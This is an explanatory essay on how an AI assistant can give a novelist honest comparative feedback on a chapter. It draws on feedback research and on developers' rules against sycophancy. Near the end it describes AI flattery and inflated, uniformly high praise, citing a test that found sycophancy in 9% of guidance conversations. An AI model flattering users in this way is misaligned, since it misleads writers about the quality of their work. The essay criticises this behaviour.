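The sample has to be random, however. The people who consult an assistant may write better or worse than the population as a whole, so a developer should run the test on the reference works rather than rely on a log of users' conversations. A good record also doesn't prove that the praise goes to the right people. An assistant that tossed a coin for each chapter would call about half of them "better than most" and have a perfect record, so the developer also has to check the assistant's ordering against readers' judgments.

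No developer seems to publish such a record for feedback on writing, but the novelist can make a small one. She could choose ten published first novels at random, avoiding famous ones, and paste each opening chapter into a new conversation with the names removed. Each time, she would ask the same question: "Is this stronger than most published first novels?" About five should get a yes. An assistant with no bias toward either answer would say yes to nine or more only about 1% of the time. If hers says yes that often, she learns almost nothing from a yes for her own chapter.

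## What does comparative feedback do to its recipient, and how should it be worded?

Suppose an AI assistant compares a novelist's chapter with a good sample of submitted first novels and correctly puts it at the 30th percentile. She might avoid sending fifty letters to agents too early, or she might abandon a book that one more draft would have fixed. For more than a century, psychologists have studied how people respond to such feedback, mostly in pupils, students and employees who received it routinely. They have done much less research on adults who asked for an opinion of something they had made.

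### When feedback lowers performance

In *Feedback Interventions*, Kluger and DeNisi summarise their 1996 meta-analysis, which pooled 607 comparisons between people who received information about their performance and people who didn't. Feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, enough to lift a typical person to about the 66th percentile of those who got none. But in more than a third of the comparisons, the people who received feedback did worse. Chance probably explains some of these results, as it would in any large collection of experiments.

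On average, good and bad news had similar effects on performance. According to Kluger and DeNisi, it mattered more where the feedback directed people's attention. They argue that people compare feedback with a goal and try to close the gap, but can attend to only a few gaps at once. If the novelist hears that her protagonist's motive comes too late, she can close the gap by rewriting the chapter. If she hears that she writes worse than most people, she may start thinking about herself, which takes attention away from the writing and stirs up feelings that interfere with it. Praise and destructive criticism both tend to direct attention to the self, and feedback containing either helped performance less than feedback without them.

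A percentile could easily have the same effect. Kluger and DeNisi link comparison with others to the question "How well am I doing relative to other people?", which competes with "How can I improve?" Thorndike, whose scale for school compositions depended on comparison, noticed by 1913 that school grades can impede learning. He suggested that grades work poorly as feedback because they compare pupils with one another and contain little detail. However, the results on praise and harsh criticism don't directly test rankings, and a percentile without praise or insult might do less harm.

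Feedback also helped more when the task was simple or familiar. A first novel is neither, so the novelist may be among the people who most need feedback but gain least from the usual kinds.

Kluger and DeNisi recommend tying feedback to a goal the person has already set, which increased its benefits in their analysis. The novelist might decide that a reader should know what her protagonist wants by the end of page one, then ask whether the chapter achieves this. Kluger and DeNisi also criticise an influential 1956 review for treating people's liking for feedback as evidence that it improves their work. An AI developer would make the same mistake by concluding that percentiles help writers because users keep asking for them.

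### Criticism and the wish to continue

A novelist with no contract also has to want to keep writing. *The Effect of Negative Feedback on Motivation* (Fong, 2014) pooled 79 studies of children and adults. Compared with positive feedback, negative feedback reduced people's sense of competence and their intrinsic motivation, which is the wish to do something for its own sake. The effect was much smaller compared with neutral feedback or none, so much of the gap may come from praise raising motivation rather than criticism lowering it.

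Negative feedback did less damage when it explained how to improve, when it used an objective standard instead of other people's performance, and when the task was interesting. This supports telling the novelist which requirement her chapter misses before telling her how many chapters are better. But Fong compared groups of studies, which may have differed in other ways. If researchers who ranked people also tended to give them duller tasks, for example, the ranking would look more harmful than it was.

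Fong also describes four levels at which feedback can operate, a distinction drawn by the education researchers John Hattie and Helen Timperley. Applied to the novelist, they might sound like this:

- **Task:** "The setting isn't clear until page three."
- **Process:** "You polished the sentences before you had settled the plot."
- **Self-regulation**, or how she checks her own work: "Before you finish a scene, ask what your protagonist wants in it."
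- **Self:** "You are a bad writer."

"This chapter is weaker than most" is a comment on the task, but a writer can easily hear it as a comment on herself. She will almost certainly take "You are in the bottom third of writers" that way, and one chapter isn't enough evidence for that claim.

Research in elementary and secondary schools also supports explaining a judgment rather than only stating it. Across many studies, pupils who received grades achieved more than pupils who received no feedback on their performance, but were less motivated. Pupils who received comments achieved more and were more motivated than those who received grades. The pooled results don't separate grades that rank pupils, such as a percentile, from grades that measure them against a standard, such as 8 out of 10, so they count against giving either kind without comments.

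### Does a rank affect people more than a score?

In an experiment that gave people both a score and a rank, a low score felt worse than a low rank, which suggests that comparison with other people is not what hurts. The participants took a mathematics test. The experimenter then told them that they had answered either six or two of eight questions correctly, and that they had outperformed either 70% or 30% of the others. Both results were assigned at random, so some people were told that they had got only two answers right but had beaten most of the others. A reward depended on the score for half the participants and on the rank for the other half.

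The score affected people's satisfaction, their good and bad moods, and their sense of belonging in mathematics, whether the reward depended on score or rank. The rank had weaker effects, and only on satisfaction and belonging. It affected satisfaction only when the reward depended on rank.

Participants seem to have taken the ranks about as seriously as the scores when they made predictions, although the ranks changed their feelings less. Those who heard that they had beaten 70% of the others expected, on average, to reach about the 65th percentile on a future test, and those who heard 30% expected about the 43rd. The 40-point difference in feedback thus produced a 22-point difference in expectations. The two scores were five points apart when converted to a ten-question test, and they produced a difference of about 2.5 points in expected scores. Participants also discounted bad news more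 than good, which suggests that the novelist might read a 30th percentile as something nearer the 40th.

This result doesn't contradict Kluger and DeNisi, because it concerns feelings and expectations, and they measured performance. It also may not apply to fiction, because six out of eight on a mathematics test is a count of correct answers, and an assistant's 8 out of 10 for a chapter isn't based on any such count. If the novelist reacts to the 8 as strongly as she would to a test result, the number with the least definite meaning could affect her mood the most.

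### Automated feedback with different standards

Two groups of researchers have tested software-written feedback on university students. In one randomised experiment, 282 students on a teacher-training course worked in groups on an online task, then received simple feedback, norm-referenced feedback, criterion-referenced feedback, or both norm- and criterion-referenced feedback. Students found the simple feedback least useful. Norm-referenced feedback alone harmed their motivation, but students who received it with criterion-referenced feedback reported better motivation.

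Criterion-referenced feedback also had a drawback. It led to more negative emotions in students who fell short of the standard, though it led to more positive ones in those who exceeded it. A novelist who learns that her chapter misses two of its three requirements may be just as upset as one who learns that it is at the 30th percentile, but she'll have a better idea of what to do next. The result for the combination suggests that an assistant needn't withhold a percentile if it also explains what the chapter does well and badly. However, this was a single course, and the students were judged as groups, which may make a poor result less upsetting.

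In two experiments, another team used exam-preparation software to show psychology students in Germany their results beside either their classmates' average or their own previous result. The first experiment included 203 students and 4,108 study sessions, and the second included 132 students and 4,690 pieces of feedback. Neither comparison clearly made students study longer or answer more questions correctly overall.

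The effects depended a little on what students valued. In the first experiment, those who cared more about outperforming others studied longer in sessions that compared them with classmates. In the second, students tended to do better on the next question after seeing the kind of comparison they preferred. The evidence for this effect is weak, and part of it was significant only on a lenient test. Still, it is a reason for an assistant to ask which comparison the user wants. Students in the second experiment agreed much more strongly that improving on their own past was a good performance (an average of 4.19 out of 5) than that beating others was (2.73), but in the first experiment the two averages were almost equal.

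Most of these students were adults, but they hadn't pasted in a novel and asked for a verdict. Someone who asks may be readier for bad news, but after three years on a book may also have more to lose than a student who gets a practice question wrong. None of these experiments shows which of these differences matters more.

### Comparison with an earlier draft

Comparing the novelist's chapter with her own earlier draft shows her progress without ranking her against anyone. It also keeps her attention on the task, because the assistant can point to the changes that helped and the ones that didn't. Even if the new draft is worse, she loses little because she still has the old one.

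Small improvements are hard to detect one at a time. Suppose each revision improves a chapter by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the judge is as accurate as the one in the earlier percentile example, which picked the better of two chapters 88% of the time when they were a full standard deviation apart. It would prefer each new draft to the previous one only 55% of the time, but after five revisions it would prefer the latest draft to the original 73% of the time. A novelist who wants to know whether her revisions are helping should therefore compare her latest draft with her first as well as with last week's.

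Saying "Here is my revision" signals which answer she hopes for, just as naming a favourite does. She could label the drafts A and B and ask which opening works better.

A writer whose second draft is better than her first hasn't necessarily become more skilled, because the second draft has had more hours of work and perhaps advice from friends or an assistant. To find out whether her skill has improved, she could compare the first draft of her latest story with the first draft of one she wrote a year ago, provided she had a similar amount of time and help for each.

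An improved draft may still be weak. An assistant that compares the novelist's drafts only with her earlier ones could report progress each time and never tell her this. If she hopes to publish, she needs a comparison every few drafts with something outside her own work, such as a recently published first novel in her genre.

### Matching the answer to the request

Someone who asks "Is this any good?" may be choosing between drafts, deciding whether to submit, trying to improve or looking for encouragement. The sample answers below use invented results, and an assistant could honestly give such answers only if it had done the reading and comparing they describe.

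**Choosing between drafts** calls for a pairwise judgment and a reason. The only works that matter are the two drafts, so a percentile would add nothing:

> "I'd keep the second of your two drafts, mainly because we now learn on page one that your protagonist wants to free her brother. I preferred it whichever draft I read first, but it was close and another reader might disagree."

**Deciding whether to submit** calls for comparison with other people's work:

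> "I preferred your chapter to 6 of 20 openings from first crime novels published in 2025, so it probably ranks between the 10th and 55th percentile of those books. In most of the openings I preferred to yours, the crime comes sooner."

Six out of twenty may sound like a failure, so the assistant should add that it judged only the first chapter and that a new book doesn't have to beat most published novels. An assistant that has made no comparisons can honestly answer, "I've read only your chapter, so I can't say where it stands among the novels agents receive."

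**Learning to improve** calls for criterion-referenced feedback with advice. Here the basis is a list of requirements, and the assistant should make clear that it hasn't ranked the chapter:

> "I checked this against your three requirements, not against other novels. The point of view and setting are clear, but unless I missed a hint, your protagonist doesn't want anything until page four. You could try moving her plan to free her brother to the first scene."

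The novelist can check this by rereading four pages. She also gets the instructional detail that made criticism less discouraging in Fong's analysis.

**Seeking encouragement** is a reasonable thing to do, and an assistant can provide it without inventing a population for the user to beat. If the chapter has improved, the earlier draft is the natural comparison:

> "I'm fairly confident this is better than the draft you showed me in March, because your protagonist now has a reason to be in every scene, though I've compared it only with your own work."

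If there is no earlier draft, or the new one is no better, the assistant can name something that works, such as a prison visit in which neither character mentions the trial. This is safer than "You're a natural storyteller", which directs attention to the writer and makes a claim that one chapter can't establish. Research on performance and research on motivation lead to different advice here, because praise can make people want to continue without improving their work. For someone close to giving up, wanting to continue may matter more that day than writing better.

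### What the developers' own rules ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), which describes how its models should behave, tells an assistant critiquing a user's work to act as a firm sounding board, not "a sponge that doles out praise". In one example, a user asks for an opinion of a haiku about eating McDonald's in a hotel room. The approved reply praises the specific details, suggests adding a sensory one, and mentions that the poem doesn't follow the traditional five-seven-five syllable pattern. OpenAI rejects a reply that offers only praise, because it doesn't mention the syllables.

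This is criterion-referenced feedback with advice, the form that the psychological evidence mostly favours. The passage on critique doesn't mention comparing the user's work with anyone else's, but OpenAI's general rules on honesty cover comparisons too. They forbid white lies told to make someone feel better and withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. Telling a novelist that her novel is better than most finished first novels, without adding that most of the novels agents receive are better than hers, would seem to break the second rule.

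By default, OpenAI wants the assistant to express doubt in ordinary language, without percentages or confidence intervals, unless the user or developer asks for them. When the assistant is unsure of a quantity, it may give a round number or a range. "Somewhere between the 10th and 55th percentile" seems to fit this exception, but "I am 95% confident" doesn't. OpenAI also wants opinions presented as subjective. Whether one chapter is better than another can be a matter of taste, but a comparative verdict can also include factual claims, such as that the assistant compared the chapter with twenty others.

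OpenAI has since revised the document. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The listed changes don't mention critique of users' work.

In *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid sycophancy, lists flattery among the things people often see as corrosive, and treats honesty and support for a person's growth as signs of real care. It also asks Claude to consider the goal behind a request as well as its literal wording. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want a lesson in writing it, but someone who wants to improve needs different help. Similarly, one novelist may want to know which draft to send, while another wants to learn to revise. None of this guidance mentions ranking a user's work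 against other people's.

Anthropic's test for sycophancy comes closer to comparison. The programmer Simon Willison, in *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*, quotes Anthropic's description of this automatic test, which checks, among other things, whether Claude gives "praise proportional to the merit of ideas". The test found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, a different setting from feedback on fiction. Proportional praise is partly a comparative standard, because a better chapter must get more praise than a worse one. But praise, like scores, can be in the right order and still be too high throughout, as when an assistant calls the worst chapter "good" and the best "magnificent".
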